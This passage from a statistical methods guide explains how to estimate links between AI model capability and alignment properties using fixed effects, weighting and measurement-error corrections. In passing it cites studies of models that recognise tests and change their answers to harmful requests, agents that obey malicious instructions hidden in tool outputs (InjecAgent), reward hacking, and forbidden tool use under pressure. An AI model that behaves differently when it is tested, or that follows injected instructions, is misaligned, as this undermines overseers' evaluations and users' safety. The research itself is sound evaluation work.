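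The correlation across the 16 models is more informative. Diep found a rank correlation of 0.24 between size and disclosure (p = 0.37), with a usual 95% interval of about −0.3 to +0.65. Size is a poor guide to how often any one model discloses: Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, disclosed in 61.4% of responses, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, disclosed in 4.0%. These results support Diep's conclusion that buying a larger model doesn't guarantee disclosure, but they don't rule out a moderate trend with size.

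Comparing models from the same developer leaves the link between size and disclosure unclear. Disclosure rises with size across Meta's four models, from 2.8% to 20.1%, but for Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which have two models each, it is slightly lower in the larger model. Fitting the published rates with a separate constant for each developer gives a rise of about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval from about −24 to +30. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from two pairs of models with equal parameter counts. DeepSeek-V3 disclosed in 74.2% of responses and its reasoning counterpart R1 in 17.6%, while the two versions of Qwen3-235B disclosed in 73.0% without reasoning and 24.4% with it.

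### Adjusting for one measured variable

Many studies adjust for a measured variable such as size instead of fitting constants. The usual tool is a partial correlation. We predict both scores from size, each with its own line, and correlate the two sets of residuals. If x and y are the scores and z is size, the result is

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) adjusted for model size in a study of 37 open models from seven families. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They measured how well each model could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and how far its answers to harmful requests shifted when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical, real or graded. Models that were better at telling the transcripts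 apart shifted their answers less. The rank correlation was −0.79, and −0.77 after adjusting for the logarithm of parameter count.

This rules out size as the main explanation, although size was already a weak candidate. The formula shows that an adjustment matters only when z is strongly related to both scores. For example, if size correlated at 0.3 with recognising tests and −0.3 with the shift in answers, the adjustment would change −0.79 to −0.77. Recognition depended only weakly on size. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it improved by about 0.07 for ten times as many parameters. Instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) improved it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

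Instruction tuning is therefore the more serious confounder. Nayan and colleagues checked it by repeating the analysis on instruction-tuned models alone, and the correlation was still −0.74. Differences between the seven families could still contribute to the correlation, since one developer's training might teach a model both to recognise tests and to ignore framing. Including a constant for each family would remove every stable difference between families, including those nobody has measured, but would add six coefficients to a regression on about 35 models. Adjusting for size removes only the effect of size, and only to the extent that the fitted line captures how size relates to the scores. A constant for each model cannot be used here because each model has only one value for each score.

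### Variables to leave out

Adding more control variables can make an estimate worse. Whether to include one depends on where it stands between capability and the property:

```
Confounder      capability <-- developer --> property
Mediator        capability --> instruction following --> property
Common effect   capability --> valid test result <-- property
```

We should control for a confounder when the question is about capability itself, though for a forecast we can leave it alone.

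Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect we want to measure. Suppose ten extra points of capability raise instruction following by eight points, and each of those raises honesty by half a point because the model is better at obeying an instruction to be honest. Capability then adds four points of honesty by this route, and a regression that controls for instruction following will miss all four. Jin and colleagues' analysis suggests that general problem-solving ability does feed into instruction following. Their conclusion depends on assuming a linear causal structure, but even the possibility makes instruction following a risky control. Controlling for a mediator is fine if the question is whether capability matters by any other route.

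Training compute is a poor control because it is a main cause of capability. Among the base models in *Safetywashing*, adamk and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between capability scores and compute. Holding compute fixed would leave less than a tenth of the variation in capability, and much of that could be measurement error.

Controlling for a variable that two unrelated properties both affect can create an association between them. Suppose that half of all models are capable and half are weak, and that half of each group refuse often, so capability and refusal are unrelated. If a test fails to produce a usable score only for weak models that refuse often, every weak model left in the data refuses rarely, while half the capable ones still refuse often. Capability then appears to increase refusal. Dropping the failed runs has this effect even if the researcher adds no variable to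 the regression.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. They scored only valid outputs, which made up 38.7% to 100% of the total depending on the model, and more capable models tended to produce more of them (rank correlation 0.55). Llama 3.1 8B gave 116 valid outputs in 300 attempts and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score would be 12.3% if all invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 73.7% if they all counted as safe. The paper reports both limits, which shows how much a model's score depends on the treatment of invalid outputs.

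## Fitting the regression with model and task fixed effects

When every cell has its own capability score, a single regression estimates the residual association:

property of model i on task j = constant for model i + constant for task j + b × capability of model i on task j + error

Least squares finds the slope b and all the constants that together minimize the sum of squared errors. In the statistics language R, the command is `lm(property ~ capability + factor(model) + factor(task))`.

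For the invented table of models M1 to M3, the slope is −0.5. The model constants are 70, 90 and 110, and the task constants are +10, 0 and −10. For M1 on Task 1, where capability is 54, the prediction is 70 + 10 − 27 = 53, which matches the actual score. Other sets of constants would fit equally well, because adding 5 to every model constant and subtracting 5 from every task constant changes no prediction. Software therefore sets one constant to zero, and only the differences between model constants, or between task constants, are meaningful.

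Even those differences need careful interpretation. M3's constant is 40 points above M1's, although its average property score is only 20 points higher. The constants compare models at equal capability, and M3 is 40 points more capable than M1. At a slope of −0.5, that capability gap predicts a property score 20 points lower, so the gap between the constants is 20 points larger than the gap between the average scores. But the slope is estimated from departures of a few points, and nothing in the data shows that it would hold over a gap of 40. We include the constants to remove differences between models, and we shouldn't use them to rank models.

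### The calculation by hand

A complete table needs no special software. From each score, subtract the row mean and the column mean, then add back the grand mean, because the two subtractions have removed it twice. For M3 on Task 1, capability gives 88 − 80 − 70 + 60 = −2 and the property gives 76 − 70 − 65 + 60 = +1. The nine pairs of remainders, with capability first, are:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
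|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | +4 / −2 | −2 / +1 | −2 / +1 |
| M2 | −2 / +1 | +4 / −2 | −2 / +1 |
| M3 | −2 / +1 | −2 / +1 | +4 / −2 |

Each row and column sums to zero for both scores, which is a quick check on the arithmetic. The slope is the sum of products divided by the sum of squares for capability. Three cells contribute −8 each to the products and six contribute −2 each, for a total of −36. The squares add up to 3 × 16 + 6 × 4 = 72, so the slope is −36/72 = −0.5. Subtracting only the model means would give a slope of +0.39.

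The correlation between the two sets of remainders is exactly −1, but only because the table contains no noise. Real remainders scatter widely.

Economists use the same regression for tables of people, firms or countries by year and call it two-way fixed effects. Wooldridge (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects, the Two-Way Mundlak Regression, and Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, sets out the subtraction formula and notes that it gives the same slope and residuals as the full regression with all its constants. He recommends taking R², the share of variation that a regression explains, from the regression on the remainders. The full regression often has an R² close to 1 merely because models and tasks differ, so a high value there is not evidence about capability.

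### Why the subtraction works

The two calculations agree because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. In a least-squares regression with several explanatory variables, the coefficient on any one variable equals the slope from regressing the outcome on the part of that variable that the others cannot predict. Here the others are the constants, and the part of capability they cannot predict is the remainder.

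The proof is short. Least squares leaves errors that sum to zero along every row and every column, and whose products with capability also sum to zero. Capability consists of a model part, a task part and a remainder. The products of the errors with the model and task parts already sum to zero, so their products with the remainder must do so too. If we write the errors out as property minus constants minus b × capability, the constants cancel and we get

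b = Σ(capability remainder × property) / Σ(capability remainder)²

This formula uses the raw property scores. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that removing the constants from the explanatory variable is crucial, but removing them from the outcome is optional. Regressing the nine raw property scores on the capability remainders also gives a slope of −0.5. Adjusting both is still better, because otherwise the differences between models and tasks hide the relation. With raw property scores, the correlation is only −0.15, and a plot would show almost no pattern.

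Regressing one set of remainders on the other gives the wrong standard error, because the software doesn't count the constants we have already fitted. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) derives the correction, which depends on the degrees of freedom.

### Removing the effects from one side only

If a researcher subtracts the model and task averages from the honesty scores but regresses the result on unadjusted capability scores, the slope will be wrong. In the invented table, it is −36/3,072 = −0.012 instead of −0.5.

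The numerator is still −36, but the denominator is now 3,072, the total variation in capability, instead of the 72 that remains after fitting the model and task constants. In a complete table, this mistake multiplies the true slope by the share of variation that remains, here 2.3%. The estimate is therefore about 43 times too small, and most researchers would report it as no association.

The mistake is common in other fields. Finance researchers often "industry-adjust" an outcome by subtracting its industry average. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Common Errors*, show that the resulting estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however much data we collect, whereas fixed effects estimates are consistent. A similar procedure in accounting research uses the residuals from one regression as the outcome of another. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using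 Residuals as Dependent Variables*, found that it typically produces biased coefficients and standard errors. It is safest to put the raw scores and the constants into one regression and let the software do the subtraction.

### Missing cells

Simple subtraction works only when every model has a score on every task. Suppose M1 has no result on Task 3. M1's average capability rises from 40 to 46, because only its easier tasks are left, and Task 3's average rises from 50 to 61, because the weakest model is gone. Subtracting these averages would make M1 look stronger and Task 3 look easier than they are. The slope from the eight remaining cells is then +0.20, which has the wrong sign.

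Fitting all the constants jointly with the slope still gives −0.5. The joint fit accounts for which tasks each model attempted, so M1's constant doesn't benefit from the missing hard task. We can get the same result by hand if we subtract the row means, then the column means of what is left, and repeat both steps until nothing changes.

A cell helps to estimate the slope only if its model has other cells and its task has other models. A model with a single result doesn't help, because its constant fits that result perfectly. To compare constants across the whole table, we also need shared models and tasks to link all the results, directly or indirectly. If some models have results only on coding tasks and the others only on law tasks, we can estimate a slope within each group, but we can't tell whether the models tested on coding are better or the coding tasks are easier.

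In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) faced such gaps in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models on nine benchmarks. Only nine models have results on every benchmark. Each model also runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent tests are expensive. One scaffold appears on eight benchmarks and another links the ninth to the rest, so the table is connected, but only barely. Hardy, Azam and colleagues warn that a Bayesian analysis, which starts from prior assumptions about the constants, will produce estimates comparing disconnected groups even though the data provide no evidence for those comparisons.

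A joint fit cannot undo the bias that comes from dropping failed runs, such as the invalid outputs in InjecAgent.

### Scores near 0 or 100

The regression assumes that the gap between two models is the same number of points on every task. That cannot hold near the ends of a percentage scale. A model that scores 38 points higher than another on a hard task can't also score 38 points higher on a task where the weaker model scores 88.

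This can create an association out of nothing. Take two models and two tasks with these scores:

| Model | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 88 |
| Strong | 88 | 98 |

Subtracting the means leaves −7 for the weak model on the hard task and the strong model on the easy task, and +7 in the other two cells. If the property is also a percentage that flattens out near 100, such as the share of honest answers, its remainders will follow the same pattern and correlate positively with the capability remainders, even if the strong model has no special strength or weakness on either task. A harm rate that flattens out near zero produces a spurious negative correlation for the same reason.

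The usual remedy is to convert each proportion p to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. The four scores above become about 0, 2, 2 and 4. The strong model is then ahead by 2 on both tasks, so the remainders vanish. Neither scale is right in every case, so it makes sense to report the slope on both and to distrust a result if the slope changes sign between them.

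Scores of 0% or 100% have no logit. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each cell, but the result depends on the number of questions. Zero successes on 20 questions gives a logit of −3.7, while zero on 200 gives −6.0.

Logistic regression avoids the problem by working directly with the counts of successes and failures. Hardy, Azam and colleagues used a version of it on the yes-or-no outcomes of 29,923 agent runs, because treating such outcomes as ordinary continuous scores is especially misleading near the floor and ceiling. But if a model never misbehaves on any task, the estimate of its constant goes to minus infinity and its data don't help estimate the slope.

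Logistic regression also has a bias that ordinary least squares does not, because error in the estimated constants distorts the slope. With only two yes-or-no results per model, the estimated slope tends towards twice its true value, and adding more models doesn't correct this. The bias shrinks as the number of results behind each constant grows. It is usually small when each cell contains hundreds of questions, but it is a serious concern for agent benchmarks with a handful of runs per model. One way to avoid it is to use conditional logistic regression, which compares only the results within each model and never estimates the model constants.

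A floor can also lie above zero, since guessing on four-option questions scores 25%. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) adjusts for unequal baselines by measuring how much of the gap between a simple baseline and a perfect score each model closed. A model that scores 80 where the baseline scores 60 has closed half the gap. This makes tasks with different baselines more comparable, although scores can still bunch up near 100%.

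### Letting the slope differ between kinds of task

Tool use and coding may have slopes of opposite sign, as in Xu and colleagues' study of deception. To estimate both, we add a variable that is 0 for tool-use tasks and 1 for coding tasks, and multiply it by capability:

property = constants + b₁ × capability + b₂ × (capability × coding) + error

The slope is b₁ for tool use and b₁ + b₂ for coding, so b₂ is the difference between them.

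We also have to decide whether to give each model one constant or a separate constant for each kind of task. Suppose a developer trains its strongest model to be honest about tool results but not about code. A single constant can't absorb an advantage that exists only in tool use, so part of that advantage ends up in the two slopes. Separate constants remove it from the slopes, but each slope then depends only on comparisons among tasks of the same kind, just as if we had run two regressions, so we need several tasks of each kind.

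If we fit one slope anyway, it is an average that gives more weight to the kind of task with larger capability remainders. Suppose the slopes are −0.4 in tool use and +0.4 in coding, and the squared capability remainders sum to 300 and 100, respectively. With separate constants, the single slope is (−0.4 × 300 + 0.4 × 100) / 400 = −0.2, although the plain average of the two slopes is zero. The difference often matters in practice. Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic replicated economics studies that used fixed effects. Effects varied significantly between groups in all but one study, and in six the average effect differed from the fixed-effects estimate by a statistically or economically meaningful amount.

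With many tasks, another option is to treat the slopes as draws from a distribution and estimate how widely they vary. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this for the link between model size and scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, letting the slopes differ by benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of training. The squared average slope was 1.12 times the variance of the slopes, so if the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative despite the positive average. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variation in slopes, more than any other source.

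### Random effects and the between-within regression

A random-effects regression uses the same equation, with the model and task constants each drawn from a normal distribution. In R's lme4 package, the command is `lmer(property ~ capability + (1 | model) + (1 | task))`.

Random effects use fewer degrees of freedom, and they can estimate effects that model constants would absorb. Benito-Santos and colleagues tested whether language models detect sexism in tweets better in English than in Spanish. They tested six single-language models, each only in its own language, so a constant for each model would have absorbed the language difference completely. They used random effects for models within architectures instead. Random effects also suit questions about tasks outside the sample. Benito-Santos and colleagues recall a classic example from linguistics, in which two researchers reach significant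 but contradictory conclusions because each treats a sample of 20 words as if it were the whole language.

For the question of capability and alignment, though, the constants will often be related to capability, which random effects assume they are not. Even a small leak from the differences between models can then change the slope a great deal. In a complete table, the random-effects slope combines the same three parts as the pooled slope, but multiplies the between-model and between-task parts by

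(error variance) / (error variance + n × variance of the constants)

where n is the number of cells per constant. Suppose the constants in the invented table have a standard deviation about 5.7 times that of the errors. With three cells per constant, the multiplier is about 1%. The sum of products becomes −36 + 12 + 3 = −21, and the sum of squares becomes 72 + 24 + 6 = 102. The slope is then −0.21. Letting in 1% of the variation between models and tasks has removed more than half of the residual association, because that association depends on so little variation to begin with.

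The between-within regression, which goes back to the economist Yair Mundlak, avoids this by adding each model's average capability and each task's average capability as ordinary variables. For the invented table, the result is

property = −30 − 0.5 × capability + 1.0 × model's average capability + 1.0 × task's average capability

A single regression gives both the cell-level and model-level slopes. The coefficient on capability is the cell-level slope, −0.5. Adding the coefficient on the model's average capability, +1.0, gives the model-level slope, +0.5.

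Wooldridge proves that in a complete table the cell-level slope equals the one from two-way fixed effects. He also proves that, once the averages are included, adding any variable that differs only between models or only between tasks leaves that slope unchanged, so parameter count and release date can change the model-level slope but not the cell-level one. Such equivalences can fail when cells are missing, and fitting the constants themselves is then safer. The method extends easily to logistic regression, where two averages can replace dozens of constants that would otherwise bias the slope. This assumes that the averages capture how the constants relate to capability.

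The averages must be of capability. Gormley and Matsa show that controlling for the group average of the outcome instead, a similar-looking practice common in finance, gives inconsistent estimates.

| Method | Slope | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | Cell level only | Other influences add the same amount to all of a model's cells or all of a task's cells |
| Random effects | A mixture of levels | As for fixed effects, and the constants are unrelated to capability |
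| Between-within | Cell level and model level, separately | As for fixed effects at the cell level; no confounding between models at the model level |

The between-within regression is usually the best choice for a complete table, because it shows both slopes and makes any disagreement between them easy to see. But its model-level slope is no more trustworthy than a correlation across whole models, because it has the same confounders and, here, a sample of three models.

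### How much variation the constants leave

Any report of a two-way regression should state how much of the variation in capability remains after fitting the model and task constants. In the invented table, 2.3% remains, and the standard deviation of capability falls from 18.5 points to 2.8. The slope of −0.5 therefore describes what happens when a model does a few points better than expected on a task, and is weak evidence about a 20-point improvement. With so little variation, small measurement errors can also change the result a lot.

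Real leaderboards may leave more. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues divided up the variance in scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had no constant for each individual model, but grouped models by architecture, by type of training and by contributor, a category that covers who submitted the model and how well they documented it. Adding up their estimates gives:

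| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks | 43% |
| Differences between groups of models | 27% |
| Groups doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks | 15% |
| Residual | 15% |

Contributor alone accounted for 9% of the variance and architecture for 4%. Fixed effects for benchmarks and groups of models would therefore leave about 30% unexplained. Fixed effects for individual models would leave less, because that 30% includes lasting differences between models in the same group. It also includes noise, so it is an upper limit on the useful variation. The benchmarks' share is large partly because the six tests chosen differ greatly in difficulty.

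To judge how much of the remainder is real, we have to separate it from noise. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this while studying whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, each divided into conditions such as exam subjects or kinds of customer request. For each model they calculated r, the correlation across conditions between its own rates and the average rates of the other models. They also estimated c, the highest correlation that a perfect prediction could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share of reliable variation specific to the model is then

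1 − (r/c)²

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. This share is similar to what remains after fitting model and task constants, because a correlation ignores a model's overall level and the other models' average represents what is common to each condition. However, it covers only variation within a model. The closest figure for capability in the invented table is 72 out of 672, or 11%.

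| Evaluation | What it measures | Share specific to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct answers in each MMLU subject | 0.04 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 |
| τ²-bench, transfers | Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 |
| DiscrimEval | Favouring one demographic group in decisions | 0.76 |
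| τ²-bench, policy | Making a booking change that airline policy forbids | 0.97 |

Blandfort and Pawar use these figures to rank the evaluations and caution against reading them as exact. The figures depend on which models are in the pool and on the estimated noise. The highest figure is particularly uncertain because the final test of airline policy had only seven conditions.

The low share for capability is a problem for anyone using exam subjects as tasks. Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so removing the constants leaves almost no real variation in capability to relate to anything. Blandfort and Pawar asked 20 questions per subject. At that number, the score of a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of about 9 points, so most of the remainder in such a table would be luck.

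Agent benchmarks have more variation from cell to cell, but it may come from the scaffold rather than the model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A constant for each pairing of model and scaffold removes the pairing's overall advantage but not its advantage on particular tasks. The study also had few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, and without repeats we can't tell how much of a cell's remainder would recur in a second run.

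## Weighting the cells and allowing for measurement error

Every score in the table is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Random error in the property score scatters the points around the fitted line without changing its slope on average, and we can reduce the effect of this error by giving noisier cells less weight. Random error in the capability score flattens the line, and weighting does not correct that.

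### Inverse-variance weights

If a model answers n questions and gets a proportion p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The same formula applies to any property score that is a simple percentage. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a cell with 400 questions and 7.1 for a cell with 50. An unweighted regression treats the two cells as equally informative.

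To find better weights, suppose both cells estimate the same quantity and we average them, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the squared standard errors. This is smallest when w/(1 − w) = v₂/v₁, so each cell should count in proportion to 1/v. Here the variances are 6.25 and 50, which gives weights of 8 to 1. The weighted average has a standard error of 2.4 points. A plain average has one of 3.8, so it is less precise than the larger cell alone.

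A weighted regression minimizes the sum of weight × squared error. In R, we add `weights = 1/variance` to the `lm` command.

Sampling error is only part of the variance. Even with unlimited questions, the cells would not lie exactly on the line, because models do better or worse on particular tasks than the line predicts. If this true scatter has a standard deviation of 5 points, we should add 25 to both variances, which makes them 31.25 and 75 and reduces the ratio of the weights from 8:1 to 2.4:1. With a true scatter of 10 points, the right ratio is 1.4:1, and weighting 8:1 would be less precise than not weighting.

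Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, warn that the usual reasons for weighting often don't apply where researchers assume they do. Their main example is research on whether American divorce rates rose after states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Earlier researchers had weighted each state by its population to make their estimates more precise, but for the first eight years after a change in the law, the unweighted estimates had standard errors about half as large as the weighted ones. This can happen because people in the same state share influences that don't average out, however many people live there, as Dickens (1990) explained in *Error Components in Grouped Data*.

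Solon and colleagues recommend checking whether the residual variance depends on n before weighting. The check regresses the squared residuals from the unweighted regression on 1/n. The intercept estimates the true scatter, and the slope estimates how much sampling error adds. Both estimates will be rough in a table of a few dozen cells, so if the cells have similar numbers of questions, equal weights are a reasonable choice.

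### Weights near 0% and 100%

A model that gets all 20 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, and therefore an infinite weight. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width error bars for this reason on a tool-use benchmark of that size. Safety benchmarks often produce cells with an estimated standard error of zero, since many models never show the bad behaviour.

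Dropping the cells is a poor solution. *Metaprop* (Nyaga, Arbyn and Aerts, 2014) describes a program for combining medical studies that automatically excluded every study with a rate of 0% or 100%. When some treatments cure everyone, excluding those studies biases the estimated cure rate downwards.

The problem also affects scores below 100%. Suppose two models would each get 90% right in the long run, but on 20 questions one gets 19 right and the other 17. The formula gives the luckier model 2.7 times as much weight, so their weighted average is 92.3% instead of 90%. *Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) describes the same bias in medical research, where a result and its estimated variance come from the same counts.

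There are several remedies:

- Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, either method implies a standard error of about 4 points.
- Weights based only on the number of questions can't favour lucky cells. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) suggests this approach for combining studies.
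- The Freeman–Tukey transformation, which Nyaga and colleagues' program offers, converts a proportion to a scale on which its variance is about 1/(n + 0.5), whatever the score.
- Logistic regression needs no estimated variances.

Another option is to calculate each cell's variance from the score the regression predicts for it. This still accounts for scores near 90% varying less than scores near 50%, but reduces the influence of luck in the cell's own score. Adding half a success and half a failure avoids the infinite weight, but *Network Meta-Analysis* notes that this correction also produces biased estimates.

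### What weighting changes

If the slope differs between tasks, weights change which tasks the answer mostly describes. In the earlier example, the slopes were −0.4 in tool use and +0.4 in coding, the squared capability remainders summed to 300 and 100, and the single slope was −0.2. If every coding cell has eight times the weight of every tool-use cell, the slope becomes

(−0.4 × 300 + 0.4 × 800) / (300 + 800) = +0.18

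Adding more coding questions has changed the sign. Solon and colleagues therefore advise reporting both weighted and unweighted estimates. If the regression is right, the two should differ only by chance, so a large gap suggests that the slope varies or that the relation is not a straight line. They also advise studying the variation directly instead of relying on weights to average it properly.

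Weights also affect how we remove the constants. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, we could adjust only the capability scores in the unweighted regression and leave the property scores raw. This shortcut fails if we subtract ordinary means and then apply the weights. In the invented table of M1 to M3, suppose M3 on Task 1 has a weight of 8 and every other cell has a weight of 1. Regressing the raw property scores on the ordinary capability remainders with these weights gives a slope of −11 instead of −0.5, because the weighted remainders no longer sum to zero along each row and column. We can avoid this error by giving the software the raw scores, the constants and the weights together, so that it uses the same weights to remove the constants.

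No choice of weights removes confounding. If a developer trains its strongest models to be honest in one particular subject, asking 10,000 questions on that subject will give a very precise estimate of the association, but the estimate will still be confounded.

### Attenuation after removing the constants

Random error in the capability score spreads the points out horizontally and makes the fitted line flatter than the true one. This is attenuation. The expected slope is roughly

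true slope × true variation / (true variation + error variation)

and the fraction that multiplies the true slope is the reliability of the capability score.

Suppose each capability score in the table of M1 to M3 has a sampling variance of 24 squared points, as we would expect for a score of 60% on 100 questions (60 × 40 / 100 = 24). Nine cells have eight independent deviations from the overall mean, so error adds 8 × 24 = 192 to the squared variation. Removing the model and task constants leaves four independent deviations, so error adds 4 × 24 = 96 to the squared remainders.

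| Regression | True variation | Error variation | Slope without error | Slope with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3,072 | 192 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 72 | 96 | −0.50 | −0.21 |

The pooled slope shrinks by 6% and the two-way slope by more than half. The constants remove 98% of the true variation in capability but only half of the error. They remove a smaller share in larger tables, and with ten models and ten tasks, 82% of the error remains.

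The economists Griliches and Hausman described this problem in 1986. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, gives a formula for large tables:

reliability after constants = (overall reliability − share absorbed) / (1 − share absorbed)

where the share absorbed is the fraction of the observed variation that the constants explain. In one study of democracy and growth, national income had an overall reliability of 0.97. Country constants absorbed 70% of its variation, which left a reliability of 0.90. Year constants absorbed another 26%, and reliability fell to 0.25. The result is very sensitive to the first number: had the overall reliability been 0.98, the final figure would have been 0.50.

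Rosenberg argues that attenuation can also shrink a slope when constants are added, so researchers can't infer from the shrinkage alone, as they often do, that confounding produced the larger slope. More data of the same quality won't distinguish the two explanations, because adding models to the table narrows the interval around the attenuated slope. In a large study, that interval can exclude the true slope even at a high confidence level.

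Halkiewicz (2026), in *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference*, analyses a case in which the constants absorb equal shares of signal and error and so leave reliability unchanged. Equal shares are unlikely for AI benchmarks, where capability varies so much between models. He also points out that if the true slope is zero, attenuation leaves it at zero, so random error in capability doesn't produce false positives in a test for any association. The error can still mislead readers about the size of the slope or its interval.

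Halkiewicz calculates that an ordinary 95% interval misses the true slope at most about 10% of the time if reliability is at least |t| / (|t| + 0.65), where t is the slope divided by its standard error. This minimum is 0.75 when the slope is twice its standard error and 0.86 when it is four times. More significant results require better measurements because the same proportional bias is larger relative to a narrow interval. The reliability of the remainders in the invented table is 72/168, or 0.43.

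This reassurance does not apply to error in a control variable. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) note in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* that such error makes statistical controls imperfect. If a researcher controls for a noisy measure of instruction following, the capability slope still includes part of the influence of instruction following, which can create a false association.

Careful measurement can avoid most of the attenuation. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) scored 27 open models on 11 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading charts, with 418 to 2,310 questions per task. Differences between tasks accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, differences between models for 36%, and the remainders for the other 20%. The remainders had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with about 1.6 points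 expected from sampling error alone. This implies a reliability of about 0.94, so a slope on these scores would shrink by only about 6%.

### Correcting for attenuation

The simplest correction is to ask more questions. With 400 questions per cell instead of 100, the expected slope in the invented table is −0.375, and with 1,200 it is −0.45. Running the same questions again also helps, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends resampling answers to reduce variance. But repeated runs only average out randomness in a model's answers, so they can't correct for a set of questions that happens to suit one model.

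A second correction uses split halves. Divide each cell's capability questions into two random halves and score them separately. Both scores contain the model's true capability on the task, but their sampling errors are independent. After removing the constants from everything, we calculate

b = Σ(second half × property) / Σ(second half × first half)

Squaring a noisy score also squares its noise, which makes the denominator too large. Multiplying two independently noisy scores avoids this, because their errors cancel on average. In the invented table, regressing the property on one half alone gives a slope of about −0.14, since each half has twice the sampling variance of the full score. The split-half formula gives −36/72 = −0.5. Economists call the second score an instrument for the first. It works because it is correlated with the first score but not with the error in the regression,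 as R-bloggers' *riddle estimate effect of x on y* (2022) explains. We can then swap the roles of the halves and average the two results.

This method needs a reasonable amount of data. In the invented table, the denominator has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 127 over many repetitions, so it would often be negative, which would make the estimate meaningless. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, point out that instrumental-variable estimates are also biased in finite samples, and argue that ignoring measurement error is sometimes acceptable.

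Errors-in-variables methods instead subtract the expected error from the denominator. The observed squared remainders average 168, and we expect 96 of that to be error, so the corrected slope is −36 / (168 − 96) = −0.5. Dividing the attenuated slope by the reliability gives the same answer, and we should divide its standard error by the reliability too.

The corrected slope depends on knowing the error variance accurately. If we believed the variance was 30 instead of 24, the slope would be −36 / (168 − 120) = −0.75. The error variance is easy to overestimate when all models answer the same questions, because the usual formula includes variation from drawing easy or hard questions. Much of that variation is common to all the models, so the task constant has already removed it. Halkiewicz notes that a correction needs a good estimate of the reliability, whereas checking that an ordinary interval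 is adequate needs only a lower bound on it.

### When the two scores share their errors

All of this assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated, but often they are related. Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy as a model's accuracy without pressure minus its accuracy when a user pushes for a wrong answer. If the researcher also uses accuracy without pressure as the capability score, a lucky run on those questions raises both scores, and capable models will look more sycophantic than they are.

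More generally, suppose each point of error in the capability score comes with k points of error in the property score. If λ is the reliability of capability and b the true slope, the expected slope is

λb + k(1 − λ)

In the sycophancy example, k is +1. After removing the constants from a table like M1 to M3, where λ is 0.43, the expected slope would be +0.57 even if sycophancy were unrelated to capability. Because this bias creates a false association, Halkiewicz's reassurance about tests of a zero slope does not apply.

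Yang and Shi (2026) designed *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* around this problem. Their study concerns performance, not alignment, but its regression has almost the same form. They tested the rule from *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) that a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent when the single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks, and does worse above that level.

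They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. For each model and domain, they compared a single agent with a team of three agents built from the same model. One agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. Each system attempted 50 tasks three times. The outcome was the gain, defined as the team's success rate minus the single agent's.

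The obvious approach is to regress the gain on the single agent's success rate. Because the gain is calculated by subtracting that rate, k is −1. Even if capability had no effect, the expected slope would be −(1 − λ), which would make the rule appear at least partly right.

Yang and Shi therefore measured capability on held-out domains. For a model's gain in telecom, its capability was the average of its single-agent success rates in the airline and the shop. The regression was

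gain = model family constant + domain constant + b × capability on the other two domains + error

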